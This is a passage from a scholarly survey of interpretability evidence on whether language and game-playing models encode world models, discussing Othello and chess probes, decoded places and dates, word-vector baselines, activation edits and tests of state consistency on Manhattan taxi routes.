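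In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues looked systematically for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours", and the one after that is "mine". The network still chose legal moves when the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

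More specific interventions had mixed results. For each square, the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. This lowered the move's probability by an average of 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. Away from the centre of the board, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons contribute to the moves that their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to predict the same move.

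These rules are about the board, so they are compatible with the network representing it. The network must compute which discs are "mine" and "yours" before it can apply the rule for a diagonal, because the list of moves doesn't state this directly. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers mainly build the board, and layers 5 and 6 use it to identify legal moves. They also found that trees worked about as well with the board decoded from the network as with the real one. This is weak evidence on its own, since the decoded and real boards are nearly always the same. The board edits are stronger evidence, because changing the encoded colour of a disc would not produce the legal moves for the new position if the local rules worked directly from the move list.

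A collection of local rules can also fully determine which moves are legal. Each rule checks for a pattern made up of the square to be filled, another of the player's discs in line with it, and one or more opposing discs filling the squares between. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns, counting every direction and distance. A move is legal if its square is empty and at least one of its patterns is present. A network that checked all 960 would apply the rule correctly in every position, even if it had no single procedure for all squares.

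The objection succeeds against the stronger claim that the network has discovered one compact algorithm for Othello. Unlike a general procedure, separate detectors could fail on patterns that were rare in training. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition and Williams's account of exploitation concern the board and how later layers use it, and neither requires this use to be elegant. Singh and colleagues also leave room for other mechanisms, since about half the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule. Earlier work found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such mixtures of sophisticated mechanisms and simple heuristics are typical of language models.

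In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared legal Othello moves with three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes on the activations could distinguish all three kinds from legal moves. They also tried a method that needs no labels and relies on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

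This does not establish that the network represents the rules. Illegal moves never occurred in training, so they might disturb the activations simply because they are unfamiliar. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the directions they found. They did find that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves reached 7.1% by the end of the game. So the network's top choice can nearly always be legal while the rest of its prediction is less reliable.

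### The same task with larger language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the task with seven kinds of language model, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained two versions of each on Othello moves, one starting from random weights and the other from weights already trained on text. When trained on all the computer-generated games, every model had an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. Starting from text-trained weights often increased errors. With only 2,000 of these games, it did so for six of the seven models, and GPT-2's error rate was 74%, compared with 49% when it started from random weights.

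Even models trained on the full set of games had error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that planning ahead is difficult for the models. This is hard to reconcile with the one-move result, because once a model has made a legal first move, the second is another one-move prediction.

Yuan and Søgaard studied the models' internal states by looking for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, in some cases without specifying which activations came from the same position. They report agreement of up to 99% and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

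I think it is weaker evidence. The mapping connects one network with another, and two networks can agree without both matching the board. The comparisons between vision and language models have the same problem. The activations also came from the last layer, just before the output. Two models that have learned to give equal probability to the same legal moves are likely to have similar activations there, however they identified those moves. The study shows that many architectures can learn the task, but not that a language model develops a representation of the board from ordinary text, since every model was trained on Othello moves.

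### Chess

Nanda's methods had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the problem was a lack of data and turned to chess, for which billions of games are available. Karvonen trained networks with eight and sixteen layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks received the games one character at a time, in the usual notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "Nf3" means that a knight moved to f3. The notation doesn't normally include the knight's starting square, so a reader has to know where the knights are.

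The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating games from memory.

Each linear probe classified a square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen treated the two players' turns separately, as in the Othello work. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network, compared with 74.7% in a network with random weights. The second figure is high because many squares are easy to guess. Unlike Garg's floor for Othello, Karvonen's comparison doesn't separate what the network computes from what a simple record of the latest moves would reveal.

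Karvonen intervened by finding a piece that the network was about to move and subtracting the vector for that piece on that square. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. The share was low before the edit mostly because the network often moved the missing piece.

After the edit, the network sometimes treated the pawn's square as empty, rather than merely avoiding moves with that pawn. Only 85.4% of its moves were legal on the real board, where the pawn was still present, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only on the edited board, such as moving a queen onto the pawn's square. However, the edit also blurred the network's representation of where other pawns were.

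Human games, unlike random ones, contain information about the players' skill. Probes could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. Karvonen also subtracted the average activations over games by weak players from the average over games by strong players, and used the result as a "skill vector". In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a skill vector raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. In ordinary games, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

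Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the kind of move a weak player would make. This makes sense for a network trained to predict moves rather than to win. But it is unclear what the vector represents, because a player's rating summarises results in many other games, whereas the network's input is a single game. The activations might represent how strong the players are or how good the moves have been so far, and the intervention has the same effect on either interpretation.

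The position on the board is much less ambiguous, even in human games, but a network may not encode it consistently. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship Othello sometimes treated the same position differently when it was reached through different openings.

### Judging the boards by each criterion

The Othello evidence is unusually good by the structural criterion because the researchers limited the mapping to a weighted sum, tested it on new games and stated which labels it used. The match is still approximate. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe that is 99.6% accurate on each square would get all 64 right in only about 77% of positions. A similarity account allows for approximate matches, but how close this one is depends on whether we count squares or complete boards.

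The inferential criteria are easy to meet, since a researcher can use a probe to learn what is on the board. The probe isn't necessary for this, because a short program can work out the position from the moves.

Exploitation is the more demanding test, and the network trained on random games passes it. Editing the encoded contents of a square changes the predicted moves in the way the rules require, which shows that the predictions depend causally on the encoded board. The network also predicts legal moves because its encoded board matches the real position, which determines which moves are legal.

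The encoded board also meets most of the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set out. It is learned, because no weighted sum of the moves can compute a series of flips. It is emergent, because the legal moves don't determine the colours of many discs. In the network trained on random games, it is close to causally complete, because the current player's view of the board determines the ideal prediction, though the shortcuts late in the game are an exception. A definition based on simulation would require that the network can use its encoded board to predict the position after a move that no one has made, and these results don't establish that.

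The target is easier to identify here than in a network trained on text. The random games were never played on a physical board, but the rules define an abstract board position after every move. The rules also provide an independent standard for errors, so Millière and Buckner's test for misrepresentation applies. Researchers could correct a wrongly encoded disc and see whether the network stops predicting an illegal move.

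Othello was a good test because success at the task depends on tracking the board, so training rewarded the network for doing so, as with line breaking. Text about cities may not reward a network in the same way, which limits what the Othello results can tell us about other networks. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work in support of the view that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions are evidence of a learned representation of the board that plays a role in prediction. But calling this representation a world model is not enough to support a claim about understanding, which needs a further argument.

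## Places and dates decoded from language models

The best-known evidence that language models encode where places are and when things happened comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract "an actual map of the world" from models trained on text.

### Reading a map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three contain places with their coordinates: 39,585 from around the world (including cities, lakes and cathedrals), 29,997 in the United States, and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain dates: 37,539 historical figures with the year they died, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates.

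They did not train any language models for the purpose. They ran each name through existing ones, mainly Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and recorded the activations for the name's last token at every layer. They then fitted linear probes to some of the names and tested them on the others. These probes were ridge regressions, which find the weights *B* that minimise

‖*Y* − *XB*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*‖*B*‖<sup>2</sup>,

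where *X* contains the activations and *Y* the coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit its examples by exploiting coincidences among thousands of activations.

The main score is again *R*<sup>2</sup>, the proportion of variance explained:

*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

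A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average location or date scores 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. The table gives scores on new names, using activations from 60% of the way through each network.

| Names | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 70 billion, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
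| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Llama-2 scored well above Pythia, a family of smaller models trained on about a seventh as much text. Adding a question about the location to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the scores.

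### Coordinates or countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that these scores could be misleading. Suppose a network has a separate direction for each country, active when a place is in that country, and represents nothing else about location. A probe could weight each country's direction by that country's coordinates, which would put every Polish town in the middle of Poland. The resulting map would look good, but the positions of the countries would be in the probe's weights and not in the network.

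To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country and then used them to locate that country's places. They measured the error for each place as the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the error was 7% when the probe was fitted with other places from the same country and 16% when it was not. For New York City, leaving out a whole borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, which is close to chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error.

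The probes generally put a country missing from their training data in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They grant that the network might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders. A feature for "Central Europe", for example, would help a probe place Poland even if it had not been trained on any Polish towns.

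Coarse information is enough to produce a high average score, so the score alone can't show that a language model encodes precise places or dates. *World Properties without World Models* describes a predictor that is given each place's true country and guesses the average position of the known places there. Its *R*<sup>2</sup> is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.91 of the largest Llama-2 model. The effect is even stronger for dates. The historical figures span almost 2,800 years, so knowing only the century in which someone died gives an *R*<sup>2</sup> that rounds to 1.00.

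Giving the probe very few labelled examples also limits what it can contribute, since a handful can't teach it the position of every country. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) worked with embeddings, single vectors that summarise whole texts, from models that companies such as OpenAI and Google offer online. They took a few early texts and a few late ones, subtracted the late vectors from the early ones, and used the result as a time axis. Projecting other texts onto it put them in roughly the right order, and a similar method worked for places. But one of their collections consists of American presidents' annual addresses to Congress from 1988 to 2019, and the names and events in such speeches reveal the date. The method therefore shows that the signal is easy to read, but doesn't show that it goes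 beyond vocabulary.

### How far word vectors get

The most direct challenge to the map comes from running the same probes without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* replaced the activations with static word embeddings, averaging the vectors of the words in a name such as "St. Peter's Basilica". Probes on these vectors, which reflect only which words occur together, explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% in years of death.

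An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns or two people with the same name. The study therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The next table compares these methods on the names that have such a vector. The correlations measure how well each method orders places within the same country from south to north and from west to east.

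| Method | *R*<sup>2</sup>, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Within-country correlation | *R*<sup>2</sup>, year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 |
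| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's *R*<sup>2</sup> on places. On years of death, their *R*<sup>2</sup> is higher than Pythia's and statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. Llama-2 is clearly better on places, where its *R*<sup>2</sup> is about 0.11 higher than that of the article vectors and its median error is less than a third of theirs.

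Whether the article vectors match Pythia also depends on the measure. The *R*<sup>2</sup> values are almost the same, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because *R*<sup>2</sup> squares the errors, a few towns placed in the wrong hemisphere can offset many placed nearly right. Pythia apparently locates most places much more accurately than the article vectors do but makes some worse mistakes. It is therefore the better choice for finding roughly where a typical town is.

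The comparison favours the article vectors in other ways. Each vector is already matched to a specific place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the place names. *World Properties without World Models* therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

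The study emphasises that the language models' advantage lies mostly in getting the country or century right. This is true of the ordinary probes, but another result suggests that Llama-2 contains more detail than those probes extract. When the study removed everything in the activations that a place's country could predict and then fitted a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The new probe would have found nothing if the activations encoded only countries. The original probe probably missed this detail because errors between countries are so much larger. After the study also removed whatever static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

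### Leaving out a continent

The hardest test in the study leaves out a whole continent at a time. Every method had an *R*<sup>2</sup> below zero on the missing continents, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average location of the missing places. When the study left out one of five periods of history, the language models did a little better than the static vectors, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and −0.11 or lower for the others.

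Part of this failure isn't evidence against a map, because longitude wraps round the globe. Suppose a network stored the exact position of every place as three coordinates in space. We fit a linear probe for longitude to places on the equator at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees east, then apply it to a place at 90 degrees west. The best-fitting weighted sum of the coordinates puts that place at about 40 degrees east, an error of 130 degrees. The probe fails because longitude isn't a weighted sum of the three coordinates, so the fitted formula works only near the places used to fit it. When the study left out the Americas, the median error in longitude was between 142 and 153 degrees for the static word vectors and both language models.

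Unlike longitude, latitude doesn't wrap round, and a single coordinate of the globe nearly determines it. Europe also shares many latitudes with Asia and North America, so a probe trained without Europe would not have to extrapolate. With Europe left out, Llama-2's median error in latitude was still 34 degrees, about the difference between Paris and Dakar. If the network contained an accurate globe that a linear probe could read, the errors would not be this large. It seems more likely that the activations encode regions, with some finer detail inside them, and that the probe learns from its examples where the regions lie.

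### How counts of words can carry geography

Word vectors contain information about latitude and longitude partly because people in different regions write about different things and in different ways. *World Properties without World Models* looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names further east, west, north or south. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to eastern places, the names of American universities such as Purdue and Baylor were closer to western ones, and "dengue" and "mozambican" were closer to southern ones. None of these words states a coordinate, but the strongest correlations reached 0.45.

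A more general explanation is that people tend to mention nearby places together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what follows if distance alone determines how often they do so. They assume that, for two names *i* and *j*,

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)*C*(*d<sub>ij</sub>*),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the names occur near each other in text, *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between the places, and *C* is some function of distance. We can then make a table of how strongly each pair of names is associated, using roughly the pointwise mutual information that appeared in Huh and colleagues' argument about convergence. Models that produce static word embeddings learn vectors whose inner products approximate this table.

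A small case shows how a map comes out of it. Take four towns at equal intervals along a road from west to east. Let the association be 1 between a town and itself, 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 at two steps and 0.125 at three:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

We find four vectors with these inner products, subtract their average, and look for the direction in which they vary most. The towns' values along this direction are in the ratio 2, 1, −1, −2. The table contained only strengths of association, not positions, but the towns are now in order along a line. The spacing is wrong, since the middle gap is twice as wide as the others, but a linear probe can correct this by combining directions. Another direction in the same vectors has the pattern 1, −2, 2, −1, and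 adding 1.4 times the first pattern to 0.2 times the second gives 3, 1, −1, −3, which is evenly spaced.

Karkada and colleagues prove that, in general, the directions in which the vectors vary most follow slow waves across the map, and later directions follow faster waves that add detail. A linear probe therefore needs only a few directions to recover rough coordinates and gains precision from the rest. For the 48 contiguous American states, they found good qualitative agreement between the patterns that distance alone would produce and those in word embeddings and a language model's activations. The same theory predicts that the months of the year form a circle, as researchers had already observed.

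The pattern can appear even when the names don't occur together. When Karkada and colleagues erased all the associations between one month and another, word embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, because thousands of other words are also seasonal. "Ski" tends to occur with both "December" and "January", which brings the embeddings of those two months closer together even if no sentence mentions both. In their mathematical model, each word's likelihood of occurring varies over the year and peaks at a particular time. Averaged over the year, the association between any two words depends only on how far apart their peaks are.

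Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found that linear probes could recover the positions of stars and other objects in the night sky from most of the models they tested, which had around 100 billion weights. The best median errors were between 12 and 21 degrees. Three months later, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to spheres and tested it on word counts from four old astronomy books. The positions recovered from these counts were also roughly right, but less precise, with a median cosine similarity of 0.68, or an angle of about 47 degrees. Guides to the stars describe neighbouring objects together, so names that share a passage tend to belong to objects that are close in the sky.

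### Does this explain the map away?

Someone who believes in world models can accept all of this. If distances between real places influence what people write, and what they write shapes the network, then the network learns geography by counting words. In the model of the seasons, the associations have their pattern because the time of year affects what people write about. Bartels's proposal requires a causal mechanism of this kind to connect a structure with its target. Given such a mechanism, a network that has learned only which words go together could still represent the world, just as a thermometer measures temperature through the height of a column of mercury.

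This reply seems right, since evidence that the geometry comes from text statistics isn't evidence that it is unrelated to the world. But the reply also applies to static word embeddings, so anyone who relies on it has to accept that a fixed list of vectors, with nothing to process them, contains a rough map of the world. That is a reasonable description of a list that researchers can read, but it makes finding a map in a language model much less remarkable.

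Text also links places that are far apart, through empire, trade and shared languages. British spelling, for example, links Australia with Britain. French Guiana uses the euro, speaks French and elects members of the parliament in Paris, but it lies between Suriname and Brazil. A network that relied on general vocabulary would place its capital, Cayenne, too close to Europe, while one that had separated location from the other influences on vocabulary would place it near the capital of Suriname. *World Properties without World Models* calls for tests like this, in which a place's location differs from what its name and the words around it would suggest. Success would exclude the simple text-based explanation that the static vectors support, but not every such explanation, because many texts state where Cayenne is.

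### Editing dates

Decoding places and dates from a network does not show that the network uses that information. Gurnee and Tegmark began to test for use by looking for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found several whose activity varies with the latitude, longitude or date of many kinds of names. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film or a book followed by "was written in 19", and held this neuron at different values, the predicted decade changed in all three cases.

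They also switched off individual neurons and looked for the Wikipedia passages where this harmed the model's predictions most. For one "space neuron", many of these passages were about Europe, such as a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For another, they were mostly about climate types. A neuron that helps the model predict "Europe" in a passage about Etna is involved in processing geographic information, but it may not use a coordinate.

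Heinzerling and Inui (2024) later studied dates more systematically in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They looked for directions in Llama 2's activations that predict which birth year the model will give for a person, then pushed the activations along these directions by different amounts. The model normally answers, correctly, that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Pushing one way along the strongest direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1932, then 1941, and pushing the other way changed it to 1887 and 1882.

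The control was very imprecise. With a stronger edit towards earlier years, the answer jumped to 1619 and then returned to 1888. The population of Zittau, a small German town, went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The edits change the size of the answer in the intended direction, but the model may output a number that is common in text. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probe to predict the real date, whereas Heinzerling and Inui trained theirs to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was true. The directions Heinzerling and Inui found might therefore represent either when Popper was born or which number comes next.

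El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 yes-or-no questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. When they shifted the second person's activations along a birth-year direction, the model changed its answer much more often than after a random shift. They found the same for years of death. The model never had to produce a year, so here the direction does more than prepare a number for output.

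### Moving a city

The evidence for coordinates is weaker. El-Shangiti and colleagues ran the same experiment with latitude and found that the edit had little more effect than a random one. The model hardly seemed able to compare latitudes. With the best prompt, it was right 56% of the time, against 50% by chance, although the researchers had kept only places whose latitude it could state correctly. A probe could still recover latitude from its activations with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.8. The activations therefore contained accessible information about latitude, but the model made little use of it to answer questions that required it.

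In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited coordinates directly in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the network's last layer. They then adjusted the activations at an earlier layer until a probe placed each city closer to its true location, which made the classifier more accurate. The classifier became less accurate when they moved cities away from their true locations, and random noise had no effect.

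The researchers also replaced the coordinates that the probe reads for Tokyo with those of Buenos Aires. As expected, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and its neighbours, but not by enough to change its answer. If those coordinates were the network's main record of where Tokyo is, replacing them should have changed the answer. The researchers also added the classifier themselves, so the result shows what later layers contain rather than what the model would write.

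Their other experiment tested the model's own predictions. The prompt said that a city's region "is located in the country of", and the correct next word was the country. Moving the activations towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.0018, or fewer than two extra correct answers in a thousand. Moving them away reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already nearly as accurate as it could be.

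The collapse is hard to interpret. An adjustment towards the true location ends when the probe's error reaches zero, but an adjustment away from it has no such limit, so 80 steps may simply have broken the network. It would be more informative to move each city to another real place and check whether the model then names that place's country, much as the Othello researchers changed a disc and checked the predicted moves.

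Another weakness of the task is that its answers are countries. A network with only directions for countries would also do better when an edit strengthened the right country and worse when it strengthened others. A test could show that coordinates matter only if its questions depended on position within a country or across borders, such as whether Warsaw is nearer to Berlin or to Kyiv.

### Cups above tables

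A model has to learn the coordinates of famous places in training, but a text can describe a layout that exists nowhere else, as with the fruit grid. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and fitted probes for six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). The linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly.

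This is weak evidence because the sentence contains the word "above". A weighted sum of the words in the input would identify the relation just as well, so by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard the network need not have learned anything. The stronger claim is that the relations combine as they should if the model represents space. The direction for "diagonally above and to the right" should then be close to the sum of those for "above" and "right".

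In the full space of activations, the angle between the two vectors averaged 67 degrees for four diagonals, where 0 would be a perfect match and 90 would mean no relation. The angle fell to 6 degrees after Tehenan and colleagues kept only the few dimensions in which the relations differed most. Some of this improvement may be real, since activations also encode much that is unrelated to space. But discarding thousands of dimensions leaves little room for a handful of vectors to point in different directions, so the result should be compared with those for other sets of related words given the same treatment.

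Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the model's activations and asked it where the object was. It gave the intended answer in 74% of 600 trials. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suspect that multi-token phrases are harder to steer, which may explain the result for "in front of" but not for "behind". If the model used a single axis for depth, steering should also work in both directions along it.

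Even the successes don't show that the model used a layout. The test counted an answer as correct if it contained the intended word, so a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would pass. A better question would require an inference. Suppose the text says that the cup is below the table and the lamp is below the cup. If an edit moves the cup above the table, a model using a layout should no longer give a confident answer about whether the lamp is above or below the table. If the edit had only made a word more likely, there would be no reason for the answer to change.

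### Decodable, learned, used, and about the world

These experiments support four claims to very different degrees. There is no serious doubt that places and dates are decodable. A weighted sum, fitted without the test names, recovers both for tens of thousands of names, which random vectors could not do. The two maps match only roughly in structure, and how similar they are depends on whether we care about countries or towns. The imaginary geographer who had lost the coordinates of ten cities could use Llama-2's activations to find them to within several hundred kilometres. But if all ten were in South America and none of the forty known cities were, the failures on missing continents would be a reason not to trust the method at all.

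Whether the map is learned in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense depends on whether an equally simple function could recover it from the input. *World Properties without World Models* ran a close version of this test by averaging the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to a name's tokens before any processing. A linear probe on this average, which amounts to a weighted sum over the tokens, had an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both after processing. By Garg's measure, the later layers recovered 70% to 75% of the variance that the first probe left unexplained. Much of the accuracy in decoding locations therefore depends on the network's processing.

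That work may consist largely of identifying the place. The article vectors already identify the place or person, and if we use them as the floor instead, Llama-2 recovers about half of the headroom for places and at most a tenth for years of death. This comparison is stricter than the definition requires, because the article vectors aren't a function of the input, but it suggests that, for people, the network adds little to knowing who someone is and which words surround their name. These figures come from a model with 7 billion weights, released in 2023. Scores rose with model size on all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, so current models may well encode places and dates more accurately, but nobody has run the article-vector comparison on them.

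There is good evidence that language models use the dates decoded from them, but poor evidence that they use the coordinates. Editing a model's birth-year directions changes both the years it states and its comparisons between people, which nearly meets the criterion of causal sensitivity. Edits to locations are either too weak to change an answer or so strong that they may have broken something else. This difference makes sense because texts often say that one person lived before another but rarely that one city has a higher latitude than another, so training favors the use of birth years more.

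The claim that the activations are about the world has the least support of the four. Real distance helps shape the statistics of text, so the text statistics and the map agree almost everywhere, and a high average score doesn't help determine which of them the activations represent. The experiment Williams proposes to distinguish them would therefore have to use the relatively few places, such as Cayenne, where they differ.

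## Whether a model that behaves inconsistently can have a world model

The experiments on cities looked for a map inside a network. A map should also affect behaviour, because the routes open to a driver depend on where the car is, not on how it got there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test that doesn't require access to activations. Some networks do well on probes but fail this test, and it is unclear whether they have a faulty world model or none at all.

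### Same state, same continuations

The test applies to any world that a finite-state machine can describe. Such a machine has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for every allowed move. For example, a lift in a five-storey building has floors 1 to 5 as its states, and its moves are U (up one floor) and D (down one floor). It starts on floor 1.

Suppose we train a network on lists of the lift's moves. The network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some small threshold, such as 1%. On Vafa and colleagues' definition, the network recovers the machine if, after every possible history, it accepts exactly the continuations that are possible from the state the lift is in. It must therefore accept the same continuations after histories that lead to the same floor, such as UU and UUUD, and a different set after histories that lead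 to different floors, since any two floors differ in which sequences of moves they allow.

Researchers more often check whether a network's next move is legal, but this can miss serious failures. Floors 2, 3 and 4 all allow both U and D, so this check can't show whether the network distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, every column is a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, so a program that picks columns at random would nearly always pass the check despite having no information about the board.

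They propose two metrics instead. *Sequence compression* compares two histories that lead to the same state. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both histories. The pair UUUD and UU scores 0 if the network accepts UUU after UUUD but rejects it after UU.

*Sequence distinction* compares histories that lead to different states, such as UUU (floor 4) and U (floor 2). Three continuations of up to four moves are possible from floor 4 but become impossible from floor 2 only at their last move: DD, DUDD and UDDD. Suppose the network accepts DD and DUDD only after UUU, but accepts UDDD after both histories. It detects two of the three real differences, so its *recall* is 2/3. Suppose it also accepts DUU and UDU only after UUU, although both are possible from either floor. It now accepts four continuations only after UUU, and two of them are real differences, so its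 *precision* is 1/2.

### The streets of Manhattan

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, east". Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks from scratch on each of three sets of sequences: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and 91 million random walks.

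Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for new pairs of origin and destination were legal, and 97% of those from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually identify which intersection the car had reached. The networks did much worse on the new metrics.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Location decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
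|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes under varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of the low scores reflect the training data. A network that predicts shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination, so it would have low recall even with a perfect street map. In the traffic data, a driver's earlier turns are evidence about which streets are slow, so even an ideal predictor might make different predictions for two cars at the same corner.

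Compression is fairer to the network trained on shortest routes, but it is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a single disagreement gave the pair a score of 0. If each continuation had 50 turns, each pair would involve 1,500 turns. If contradictions occurred independently on one turn in 2,000, a network would fail slightly more than half the pairs. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with very rare contradictions.

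Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. They fixed the intersections in their real places and followed each route along real streets, adding a new street only when a turn matched no real one. The random-walk network's map included streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map. But the researchers built these maps by assuming that all the routes came from a single map, so the maps don't show what the activations contain.

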